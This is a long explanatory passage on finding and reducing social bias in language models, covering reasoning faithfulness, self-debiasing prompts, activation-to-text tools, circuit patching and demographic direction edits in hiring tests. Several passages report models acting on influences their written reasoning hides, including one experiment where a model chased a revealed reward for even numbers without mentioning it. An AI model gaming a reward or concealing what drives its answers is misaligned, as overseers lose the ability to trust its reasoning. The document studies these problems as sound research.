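A chain of thought is most worth reading when the model needs it to reach an answer. Some problems take more steps than a model can complete internally, so it has to write down intermediate results. Emmons and colleagues (2025) distinguish this kind of reasoning, which works as computation, from reasoning that only rationalises. A model can decide whether to interview someone without writing any steps, so screening decisions are among the less promising places to look for faithful reasoning. Even necessary reasoning can be incomplete, since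 a model may work through a candidate's qualifications in writing while the name affects how it weighs them.

Models may also need written steps for fewer problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

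Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, looked at the relation between reasoning and bias more directly, in five open models. They used BBQ, a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social groups. An ambiguous BBQ question might describe two people of different races at the scene of a crime and ask who committed it, when the right answer is that there isn't enough information. The basic bias score is

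s = 2 × (stereotyped answers ÷ answers other than "unknown") − 1

A model that picks the stereotyped person in 60 of 80 such answers scores 0.5, and one that picks each person equally often scores 0. For ambiguous questions, the benchmark multiplies this score by the share of wrong answers, so a model that usually answers "unknown" gets a low score even if its few guesses are stereotyped.

The correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers was mostly below 0.6. At 0.6, bias in the reasoning would account for about 36% of the variation in bias in the answers, making it a weak but not useless guide. The true correlation may be somewhat stronger, because another language model judged which reasoning was biased, and any random errors it made would lower the measured correlation.

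Rajwal and colleagues also inserted reasoning into the prompt. Unbiased reasoning made the answers less biased in all five models, and biased reasoning made them more biased. This is good evidence that the text before an answer affects the answer, but it doesn't show that a model's own reasoning includes everything that affected its answer.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised bias in some of the five models and lowered it in others. It may help in hiring. Arcuschin and colleagues found gaps of 3 to 5 points with reasoning, while Karvonen and Marks found gaps of 6 to 12 points in an earlier study of the same résumés, where the reasoning never mentioned race or gender. They also reported that reasoning reduced the bias. But the two studies built their pairs differently, so reasoning may explain only part of the difference.

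### Giving the explanation back to the model

If text in the prompt can change how biased an answer is, a model's own account of bias might help reduce it. In an early version of this idea, *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick et al., 2021) first showed that large language models could recognise undesirable attributes in their own output from a short description. Its debiasing method compares each possible next word's probability after the ordinary prompt with its probability after a prompt that encourages biased text. Suppose "hysterical" has a probability of 2% after the ordinary prompt and 10% after a request for sexist text. The rise suggests that the word is sexist in this context, so the algorithm lowers its original probability. This requires a model to recognise biased text, which is easier than knowing what caused its own output. The method reduced bias in tests on two English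 datasets but did not eliminate it.

Later methods have the model explain before it decides. *Self-Debiasing Large Language Models* (2024) introduced one such approach for ambiguous BBQ questions. As *DeCAP* (2025) describes it, the model first explains which answer options are invalid and then answers with that explanation in its prompt. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) includes a similar prompt for yes-or-no decisions, in which the model first writes about how to avoid stereotypes and then decides with that text in its context.

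BAME (Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Explanation) uses a model's explanation of its own earlier output. In *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025) asked three models for 24 short stories about workers in each of 25 occupational groups. They counted the characters by gender and ethnicity, showed the model the counts and asked it to explain them. They then requested new stories with an "equal and balanced" mix and included the explanation in the prompt. A comparison prompt asked for balance without the explanation. This table gives the share of occupational groups with exactly 12 women and 12 men.

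| Model | Original prompt | Request for balance | BAME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44% | 64% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 84% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 44% | 32% |

On gender, BAME beat the simple request only with Claude, and with GPT-4 Turbo its results were less balanced than the original prompt's. It did better on combinations of gender and ethnicity, such as Hispanic women. Dimgba and colleagues divided each combination's share of the characters by its target share, so 1 is ideal. Llama's ratios ranged from 0.6 to 1.8 with the simple request and from 0.85 to 1.3 with BAME. GPT-4 Turbo's range barely narrowed, from between 0.65 and 2.0 to between 0.63 and 1.8.

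These gains are hard to attribute to the explanations. The BAME prompt also asked for balanced genders "within each ethnicity", a phrase missing from the simple request, and BAME did best on that balance. An explanation written in response to the counts may also repeat which groups were over-represented, which could help the model correct the mix even if the explanation is wrong about the cause. A comparison with deliberately false explanations would help separate these possibilities.

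The explanations of the stories also varied a good deal between models. For management jobs, Claude's explanation cited Western media and literature in its training data, while Llama's was that it might have been trying to correct a historical imbalance. Dimgba and colleagues observed that the explanations never contradicted the output, but the models had the counts in context when they explained them. The researchers treat the explanations as text that reveals recurring associations and don't attribute intentions to the models.

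*White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (2024) examined whether models describe some groups as active leaders and others as helpers. Adding a simple instruction to avoid this bias sometimes made it worse and sometimes reversed its direction.

### Translating activations into text

A newer group of tools produces explanations in words without relying on what the model writes. They translate its activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one that consists of two language models. A verbaliser V receives an activation h and writes a description of it. A reconstructor R receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training adjusts both to minimise the average of

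‖h − R(V(h))‖²

which is the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction. A description that omits too much makes the activation hard to recover. Before this stage, both models practise on summaries of ordinary text, which keeps the descriptions readable.

The training objective allows some errors in the descriptions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the score compares a reconstruction with a single activation, so training doesn't require a description to rule out other accounts of that activation. A description might also omit an applicant's sex with little effect on the score if sex accounts for only a small part of the activation.

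Activation oracles learn to answer questions about a model's activations by training on questions whose answers researchers already know. The training tasks in *Activation Oracles* (2025) include questions about the instructions a model received, yes-or-no classification and predicting neighbouring words. An investigator can then ask the oracle a specific question, such as whether the model represents an applicant as a woman.

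Some evidence suggests these tools can recover personal characteristics. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the tools' descriptions revealed a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer it from context. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether Qwen3-8B, a small model, could identify a writer's age group and native language. With almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the writer's text. A model's answers about a person may therefore reveal less than its activations contain.

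During testing, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, a behavior that comes close to a social bias. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from slight cues that the user was not a native English speaker, and references to Russian appeared in them well before the Russian reply began. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. LatentQA (2024), an earlier system that answers questions about activations, addressed social bias more directly. Its developers used it to steer a model away from stereotyped sentences.

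Finding an attribute in an activation does not show that it affects the decision. A model may represent an applicant as a woman and still give her the same salary estimate as a man. Bazzani and Mossing came closer to testing influence by marking a wrong answer with a symbol that had marked the right answer in 30 earlier questions. When Qwen answered incorrectly, they removed the symbol to see whether the answer changed, and a judge tried to predict the result from the activation's description. The judge's predictions improved early in training and then stalled, and better versions of the tool did not help. They also cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which such tools were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. An audit with counterfactual pairs can test this directly by making the edit.

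Descriptions may be more useful for suggesting causes for investigators to test. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions revealed a reward for even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward did appear in descriptions of its activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's activations as it ran. This made odd answers much more common. An investigator could use the same procedure to change a female applicant to a male applicant in a description and see whether the model's salary estimate rises.

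These tools' descriptions also often contain false details about the text that the model has read, though their broad themes are more reliable, as are claims that recur across neighbouring words. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the errors by rewarding true claims at the end of training, but when they did so throughout, the descriptions became vague. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that readers can check claims about the text against the text itself, while claims about the model's internal reasoning are harder to verify. The tool also writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, so running it on every word of a long document takes too much computation. Even so, Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that inspect activations directly, because models may do more of their thinking without writing it down.

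## Locating the parts of a language model that carry a bias

Descriptions of activations can suggest causes of a biased answer. An investigator who has the model's weights can test these causes by altering one part of the computation at a time and checking whether the output changes. If a few parts produce most of a bias, developers might be able to repair them and leave the rest of the model alone. Since 2020, researchers have repeatedly found small groups of components that disproportionately influence biased output, but using these findings to remove the bias has proved much harder.

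### Patching a sentence about a nurse

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) developed the basic experiment on GPT-2 in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They gave the model the unfinished sentence "The nurse said that" and recorded the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Then they changed "nurse" to "man" and recorded the probabilities again.

| Sentence | "he" | "she" | Ratio of "he" to "she" |
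|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 |
| The man said that | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |

Causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, measures how much of this change passes through a particular component, such as one attention head. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects their disease. The drug then affects the disease both directly and indirectly, through the aspirin. In the language model, the changed word corresponds to the drug and the attention head to the aspirin.

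To measure the indirect effect, the investigator saves the head's activation from the sentence about the man. The model then processes the sentence about the nurse again, but with the saved activation in place of the head's own. Researchers call this replacement patching. The prompt is still about a nurse, so any change in the pronouns must come through that head. If y is the ratio of "he" to "she", the three effects are

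total effect = y(man) ÷ y(nurse) − 1

indirect effect = y(nurse, with the head's activation from "man") ÷ y(nurse) − 1

direct effect = y(man, with the head's activation from "nurse") ÷ y(nurse) − 1

The total effect here is about 93. If patching one head raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.21, that head's indirect effect would be 0.5. The direct effect is the change that remains when the word changes but the head's output is kept the same as for the original word.

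Using "man" as the comparison gives a high score to any component that carries gender from a noun to a pronoun, whether the gender comes from a stereotype or, as in "The man said that he", from the meaning of the word. Switching off such a component might weaken the stereotype about nurses but could also make the model worse at choosing pronouns for men and women.

### The heads and neurons behind gender bias in GPT-2

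For attention heads, Vig and colleagues used longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits the nurse and "was screaming" fits the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and patched the weights that each head gave to the earlier words. In GPT-2 Small, patching 10 of the 144 heads had as large an effect as patching all of them, and the first six heads the search selected were in two adjacent middle layers. Ten heads could match the total partly because many of the other heads reduced the effect, offsetting those that increased it.

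The researchers also patched neurons, which in this study are the individual numbers in an activation. Patching about 4% of them matched the effect of patching them all, and more than half of these were in the model's initial word representations or its first layer. When the researchers patched neurons one at a time, the effects added up to only 4.0, but patching all of them at once had an effect of 112.3. Testing neurons individually can therefore badly underestimate their combined effect.

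A copy of GPT-2 Small with random weights had a total effect of 0.12 on the same sentences, which confirms that the model learned the association in training.

### Retraining only the located heads

In *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) tested whether this kind of search helps reduce gender bias. They used three methods to look for the heads in GPT-2 Small that bring gender information to the end of sentences like the one about the nurse. The first was Vig's. The second removed connections one after another and restored those whose removal changed the pronoun probabilities. The third learned a mask over all the heads at once, with a penalty for selecting many heads or changing unrelated predictions.

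Five heads appeared in all three top tens. But the heads were mostly in the last layers, whereas Vig and colleagues had found theirs in the middle of the same model. Chintam and colleagues suggest that the test sentences caused the difference, since the earlier search for heads had used sentences in which the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. If so, the parts that a search finds using one kind of sentence may not be the parts that handle gender in other kinds.

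They then retrained selected parts of the model on sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. The last three columns of the table show how often the model preferred the stereotyped version, so 50% would be neutral. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Parts retrained | Perplexity | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
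| None | 23.7 | 58% | 63% | 84% |
| Whole model | 34.2 | 59% | 60% | 82% |
| Ten random heads | 27.7 | 58% | 61% | 83% |
| Last four attention layers | 26.7 | 58% | 60% | 81% |
| Ten heads found by the mask | 27.8 | 55% | 62% | 81% |

Retraining the located heads gave the best result on CrowS-Pairs, which covers a wider range of gender stereotypes than the other two tests, and retraining random heads gave no improvement there. On WinoBias, however, retraining random heads worked slightly better. Retraining the located heads damaged the model's predictions much less than retraining the whole model did, but no less than retraining random heads did, so this advantage seems to come from changing only ten heads, whichever ten they are. Even after the best of these repairs, the model chose the stereotyped pronoun for 81% of the sentences about professions.

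### From components to connections

Later work examines the connections between components. Each component adds its output to a running total that later components take as input. An edge is the connection from one component to a later one, and patching it changes only what the later component receives from the earlier one. A circuit is a set of edges that together produce a behaviour.

By one count, GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges and Llama-3 8B has 542,257, so patching each of them over hundreds of prompts would take a great deal of computation. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the results for all edges from two ordinary runs of the model and one calculation of gradients. The score for the edge from component A to component B is

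score(A → B) = | ∇_B L · (a_A, original − a_A, altered) |

L is the measure of bias, a_A is A's activation on the original or the altered prompt, and ∇_B L is the gradient of L with respect to B's activation. For example, suppose each activation is a single number. If L rises by 0.5 for each unit increase in B's activation, and A's activation differs by 0.2 between the prompts, the score is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. On average, this method recovered known circuits better than the slower automated methods that Syed and colleagues compared it with.

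The score is a first-order approximation, which treats L as changing in a straight line. It can be badly wrong when an effect levels off, a problem that integrated gradients also address. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction.

### Circuits for "us" and "them"

After *Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (2025) used edge scores to study gender and nationality bias in two sizes of GPT-2 and in Llama-2, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, applied them to what they call us-versus-them bias. A model has this bias if it continues sentences about "us" more positively than sentences about "them". Their 660 prompts combine 165 identities with four sentence patterns, as in "Consider yourself liberals. We are so". The identities range from religions and ethnic groups to football fans. The bias measure uses a list of words that people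 have rated for happiness:

L = average over prompts of (probability of positive next words − probability of negative next words)

For the main results, Prama and colleagues compared each prompt with a version in which "abc" replaced the identity. The circuits therefore show which edges respond to an identity such as "liberals", but not which ones respond to the difference between "we" and "they". When the researchers swapped the pronouns instead, the resulting circuits generally reproduced the models' scores less well.

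The highest-scoring edges were mostly in the middle and late layers. To test whether a small circuit could account for the bias, the researchers kept the top 30 edges and disabled the rest.

| "We" prompts | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the full model | 0.277 | 0.250 | 0.175 | 0.233 |
| Difference with only 30 edges | 0.168 | 0.214 | 0.142 | 0.150 |
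| Difference as a share of the full score | 61% | 86% | 81% | 64% |

For "they" prompts, the difference was between 69% and 85% of the full score. Prama and colleagues conclude that the circuits recover a substantial part of the signal. This conclusion is fair for GPT-2 Small, where fewer than one edge in a thousand reproduced about two fifths of the score. But in every model the circuits left out most of the signal, so repairing only these edges would probably leave much of the bias in place.

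In all four models, the next-word score is higher for "they" prompts than for "we" prompts (0.293 against 0.277 in GPT-2 Small), which at face value is the opposite of the bias under study. However, 30-token continuations showed the expected bias and were more positive for "we" prompts by 0.057 to 0.108.

Further training also changed the circuits. Prama and colleagues trained each model on the works of Shakespeare and, separately, with a procedure meant to reduce the bias, and compared the top 300 edges before and after. After the Shakespeare training, GPT-2 Small kept at least 88% of its top edges, but Llama-2 kept only 2% of its top edges for "we" prompts. After the debiasing procedure, GPT-2 Small kept 98%. Llama-3 kept none of its top edges for "we" prompts, but 84% of those for both kinds of prompt combined.

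Some of this movement may be noise in the rankings. The researchers can't rule that out, because they did not compare rankings of the same model from different sets of prompts. If the movement is real, developers would have to search again after each round of training, even training unrelated to bias.

### What patching the circuits damaged

Prama and colleagues next patched the top 1% of edges and, for comparison, the same number of random but highly active edges. The top 1% is about 325 edges in GPT-2 Small and 5,400 in each Llama model, far more than 30. They then measured three general abilities. CoLA tests whether a model can recognise grammatical sentences, HellaSwag tests whether it can choose a sensible continuation, and WikiText-2 tests how well it predicts text from Wikipedia.

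| Effect of patching 1% of edges | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in bias, top edges | 3.2% | 14.8% | 26.4% | 35.6% |
| Fall in bias, random edges | 1.6% | 5.7% | 6.3% | 9.9% |
| Fall in CoLA, top edges | 9.3% | 12.3% | 18.2% | 20.7% |
| Fall in CoLA, random edges | 13.0% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 19.0% |
| Fall in HellaSwag, top edges | 7.0% | 23.7% | 64.2% | 54.0% |
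| Fall in HellaSwag, random edges | 5.5% | 29.0% | 65.6% | 50.4% |
| Rise in WikiText-2 perplexity, top edges | 440 | 2,020 | 6,256 | 101,349 |
| Rise in WikiText-2 perplexity, random edges | 1,576,099 | 1,536,265 | 8,023 | 303,301 |

The top edges clearly matter more for the bias than random ones do, but patching them left the models barely working. It raised Llama-3's perplexity most of the way to 128,256, the perplexity of a program that gives every token in Llama-3's vocabulary the same probability. A model in that state may score as less biased simply because it no longer predicts sensible words.

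Prama and colleagues interpret the damage as evidence that the same edges serve both the bias and general language ability. This is less certain because patching random edges did about as much damage or more. The results could also mean that the model breaks whenever thousands of its active edges are patched. Patching only the 30 edges of each circuit and repeating the three tests would be more informative. The researchers present the patching as a diagnostic, not as a way to debias a model.

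The experiment also shows that an attribution score can change much more than the behaviour it is supposed to explain. In GPT-2 Small, patching the top 5% of edges lowered the attribution score by at least 90% but the measured bias by only 5.7%.

### Neurons that respond to stereotypes

D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, searched GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B for neurons that respond to stereotypes. In GPT-2 Small, D'Souza first looked for neurons that activated more strongly for a stereotyped word than for an anti-stereotyped or unrelated word in the same sentence. The ratio between these activations exceeded 700,000 for one neuron, but a ratio can be that large simply because its denominator is close to zero. D'Souza then removed the highest-scoring neurons one at a time by setting them to zero. No removal lowered the likelihood of the stereotype by more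 than 2.4%, the average change was at most 0.03%, and between 41% and 51% of removals made the stereotype more likely.

The second search used a probe, a small classifier that distinguishes stereotyped from anti-stereotyped sentences using a model's activations. Its accuracy was 73% for GPT-2 Small and 80% for Llama. D'Souza ranked the neurons by their contribution to the probe, measured with Shapley values. Removing the top 5% or so reduced the probe's accuracy to chance, but setting the top neurons to zero in the models themselves barely changed how often they preferred stereotyped sentences. Llama's rate fell from 58.2% to 57.7%, and GPT-2 Small's changed by about a tenth of a point.

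D'Souza's explanation is that the information is spread over many neurons and reaches the output by several routes. In GPT-2 Small, a probe that read only the initial word representations, before any layer had processed them, was also 73% accurate. Another, simpler explanation may be that a probe can succeed by recognising the words that differ between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, even if the model doesn't use the same neurons to choose between the sentences. Vig and colleagues made a similar objection to probes in 2020, when they argued for testing components by intervening on them.

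### Copying activations from an earlier version of the model

People tend to judge a harmful side effect as more intentional than a helpful one, even when the person responsible cared about neither. This is called the Knobe effect. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) reports successfully correcting this bias in language models. The study tested three models before and after post-training, asking each to rate intentionality from 0 to 10 in 80 short scenarios. The table gives the average rating for harmful side effects minus the average for helpful ones.

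| Model | Before post-training | After post-training | After patching the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 0.03 |

For the last column, Raimondi and colleagues ran both versions on the same scenario and copied the activations at one layer from the earlier version into the later one. They describe this as patching a single critical layer, but they copied the running total of everything the preceding layers had contributed. Patching at layer 15 therefore amounts to running the earlier version up to layer 15 and the later version from there on. The experiment shows that the later version's remaining layers don't recreate the bias from the earlier version's activations, but it doesn't show that one layer contains the bias. The researchers also chose the best layer using the same 80 scenarios on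 which they reported its success.

Average accuracy on four general tests fell by 1.5 percentage points or less, but some individual scores changed much more. Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, dropped from 55.9% to 46.1%, most of the way back to the old version's 42.6%. Its score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, rose from 53.4% to 59.3%, almost exactly the old version's level. These changes are what one would expect if the patch undid much of the post-training, including parts that the developers wanted.

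The method also needs an earlier version of the model without the bias. One may be available if post-training introduced the bias, but Yahia and colleagues found that a preference for stereotyped sentences can appear very early in pre-training. Success with the Knobe effect also may not carry over to race or gender bias, because the Knobe effect is not a difference in how a model treats groups of people.

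### From locating a bias to repairing it

The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats finding the components behind a behaviour and changing them as separate steps. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) supports this separation for factual knowledge. It used one method to locate the layers that seemed to hold a fact, and others to change the fact by editing particular layers. After accounting for which layer was edited, the fact's apparent location explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in editing success. The study did not test stereotypes, but the bias experiments give little reason to expect a closer link between location and editing success for bias.

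The location also depends on the bias and on the test. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) examined models that reason worse when told to adopt certain identities. Patching in activations from a neutral persona improved the reasoning, with the largest effects in early feed-forward layers (which transform each position separately) and middle attention layers. *It's How You Ask* (2026) studied prompts whose wording is associated with one gender and found the strongest effects in the first eight of 28 layers, across 1,034 pairs of prompts. But the effect at layer 22 was only about 17% below the peak, and a change made early has more layers in which to spread.

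More selective changes may do less harm. ROBIN, a method from *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (2026), ranks heads by their sensitivity to fairness tests. It then removes only the part of the output associated with bias from the 20 most sensitive heads. This reduced the gap on WinoBias in all four models tested and raised the loss on ordinary text by at most 7.2%. For a model with a loss of 3, a 7.2% increase would raise perplexity from about 20 to 25. This damage is noticeable, but far smaller than the damage from patching thousands of edges.

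### Larger models

Much of this evidence comes from GPT-2, whose smallest version has 117 million weights. GPT-2's answers to questions about nurses are weak evidence of how a current chatbot screens job applicants. *Interpreting Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers had mostly applied patching to models of this size because of the computation it takes. That study traced gender bias in larger models from the Llama and Mistral families, using targeted patching and the gradient approximation, which takes less computation.

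The us-versus-them and Knobe experiments reached models with seven to nine billion weights. Raimondi and colleagues also measured the Knobe effect in Gemma-2-27B but reported no patching results for it. Its gap after post-training was 6.07 points, the largest in their study. Results from the four models in the us-versus-them study hint that repair may get harder with size. The circuits for "we" and "they" prompts shared 76% of their edges in GPT-2 Small but only 33% in Llama-3 8B. Prama and colleagues warn against treating this as a general trend, because the models also differ in design and training data.

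Only the developers of the most capable commercial models can run such experiments on them. Anthropic's test with "reward" and "penalty" in Claude Opus 4.6 was an intervention of this general kind, though it did not concern social bias.

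## Editing out the directions that encode race and gender

Patching a component replaces all the information it carries, including information unrelated to bias. A narrower method changes only the part of an activation that differs between groups. The thousands of numbers in an activation can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If prompts about women tend to produce points on one side of that space and prompts about men on the other, the direction from one side to the other is a demographic direction. Developers can move activations along this direction while the model runs, which changes its behaviour without retraining.

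### Three edits along one direction

To find the direction, an investigator runs the model on many prompts about each group, averages the activations for each group and subtracts one average from the other:

r = m₁ − m₂

Dividing r by its length gives u, a direction of length 1. Multiplying the numbers in an activation v by the matching numbers in u and adding up the products gives v · u, the activation's position along the direction. There are three common edits:

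adding the direction: v′ = v + αr

removing it: v′ = v − (v · u)u

moving to the midpoint: v′ = v − (v · u − b)u, where b = (m₁ · u + m₂ · u) ÷ 2

Suppose the average position is 3 for prompts about women and 1 for prompts about men, and two applicants are at 2.8 and 1.2.

| Edit | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Adding the direction with α = −½ | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Removing it | 0 | 0 |
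| Moving to the midpoint | 2 | 2 |

Adding the direction, which researchers call steering, shifts both applicants equally and leaves the difference of 1.6 between them. Removing the direction eliminates the difference but puts both applicants at 0, where ordinary prompts rarely fall, so the later layers may respond unpredictably. The midpoint edit also eliminates the difference, but it puts both applicants at 2, which is a normal position.

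Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, worked out the general form of this edit, which they call affine concept editing. They point out that earlier methods treated zero as the absence of a concept without justification, since typical activations are often far from zero. Their formula replaces an activation's position with any position the developer chooses:

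v′ = v − (v · u)u + (m₂ · u)u + αr

In the example, α = 0 moves every applicant to 1, the average for men, and α = 1 moves every applicant to 3, the average for women. Setting α to ½ moves them all to 2, the midpoint.

### What earlier erasure methods left behind

In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues found a gender direction in word embeddings, which are fixed lists of numbers that represent words. They removed it from words such as "nurse" that are not gendered by definition. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of the bias survived. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". They also took the 5,000 words with the strongest gender leanings in the original embeddings and trained a classifier on the edited embeddings of 1,000 of them. The classifier identified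 the original leanings of the other 4,000 with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 98.3% for the unedited embeddings.

Later methods were more thorough. INLP (iterative nullspace projection, 2020) trains a simple linear classifier to predict the protected attribute, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats the process. LEACE (2023) makes the groups' average activations identical, which guarantees that no linear classifier can recover the attribute. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) points out that these methods are hard to apply to chatbots because they need labels that are often unavailable for individual tokens. LEACE's guarantee also doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers like Gonen and Goldberg's. A language model's layers are nonlinear too, so the model might still use information that no linear classifier can find.

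A model may not use all the information in its activations, so only a test of its decisions can show whether an edit has removed enough information about race or gender.

### Hiring gaps that appear in realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks ran such a test with up to 120 real résumés of information technology workers. Each résumé had four versions, with names and pronouns that suggested a Black man, a Black woman, a White man or a White woman. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias. The first was a short reminder of discrimination law, and the second emphatically forbade discrimination in either direction. The third told the model to check for hidden assumptions, and the fourth set out principles of equal opportunity at length.

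The warnings seemed to work with a simple prompt. The average racial gap in interview rates was at most 2 percentage points in each of the four open models. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and text about the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's text, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to nearly 12, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had average gaps of 7 to 9 points.

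Asking for brief reasoning before the answer reduced the gaps in GPT-4o, Gemini and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet to below 4 points. Adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought them back up to between 5 and 8 points. In a similar test of Claude 4 Sonnet, the decision flipped for 63 résumés, and the model's reasoning did not mention race or gender for any of them.

Whenever realistic details produced a clear gap, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, although the gender gaps were generally smaller. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gaps, but they stayed about the same size when it was deleted. Text from Palantir for a job in Texas produced gaps in the same direction.

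*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports no significant differences in hiring rates by race or gender in any of the models it tested. One possible reason is that its prompts may not have been realistic enough to reveal bias. The models Karvonen and Marks tested also looked fair until the prompt resembled a real one.

### How the midpoint edit closed the gaps

Karvonen and Marks calculated race and gender directions from short artificial scenarios and applied the midpoint edit to every token at every layer of the four open models. Before normalising each direction, they divided each of its components by how much that component usually varies, to reduce damage to the Gemma-3 models. With this rescaling, the edit doesn't fully equalise the groups' average activations, so it lacks LEACE's guarantee. In preliminary tests, simply removing the directions left the Gemma-3 models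 unable to give valid answers.

The edit typically reduced the average gap to less than 1 point, and always to less than 2.5. The table shows average interview rates across the four warnings in the test with Meta's text. The last column gives the percentage-point change in accuracy on the MMLU exam questions.

| Model | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
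| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5% | 80.7% | 79.5% | 79.1% | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2% | 85.1% | 86.5% | 86.9% | −1.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3% | 58.6% | 66.9% | 67.1% | −3.7 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% | 45.5% | 33.2% | 32.7% | −0.1 |

The gaps nearly disappear, but the interview rates move differently in each model. In Gemma-2, both groups' rates end up between the two original rates, as one would expect from a midpoint. In Gemma-3 12B, both end up well above either original rate. Mistral's rate for White candidates hardly changes, while its rate for Black candidates falls by almost 13 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in overall interview rates mainly to the correction of the bias, which is plausible for Gemma-2. But closing a gap doesn't require raising both rates above where either started, so the edit must also have made Gemma-3 12B more lenient.

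An employer who used the repaired Mistral model would interview fewer Black applicants and about the same number of White ones. That is the right correction only if the original model was too generous to Black candidates, rather than too harsh on White ones. We can't tell which from the paired résumés, because they don't show which interview rate was appropriate.

Averaging over the four warnings also hides some remaining gaps. In Gemma-3 12B, the racial gap after editing favoured White candidates by 2.7 points with one warning and Black candidates by up to 1.8 points with the others, so the average was close to zero. The largest gap after editing in the Meta test was 5.4 points, in the same model. With one warning, women received 124 interviews and men 112, out of 222 applications each. Some of this may be chance, but an employer is likely to use a single prompt, so the results for individual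 prompts matter more than the average.

The strongest evidence for the edit comes from a test without names. Karvonen and Marks anonymised the résumés and added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly White one (Georgetown or Emory). Mistral and Gemma-3 12B favoured candidates from the Black colleges by an average of 7.6 points. After the edit, Mistral favoured candidates from the White colleges by 1 point and Gemma-3 12B by 2.2 points. Since the directions came from a separate set of artificial scenarios, the result suggests that the models were using the college largely as a proxy for race. The edit also has an advantage over deleting information from the résumé, because the employer can still see where the candidate studied.

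The study covered only two racial groups and two genders. It did not reproduce a full hiring process, and its prompts typically lacked a detailed job description. The researchers also could not try the edit on GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini because their weights are private.

### A race edit that did not transfer

An edit found in one setting may fail in another. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) studied Gemma 2B, a much smaller model with a bias in the opposite direction. It admitted 62% of fictitious university applicants with White names and 50% with Black names. Prompting it not to discriminate made the bias worse.

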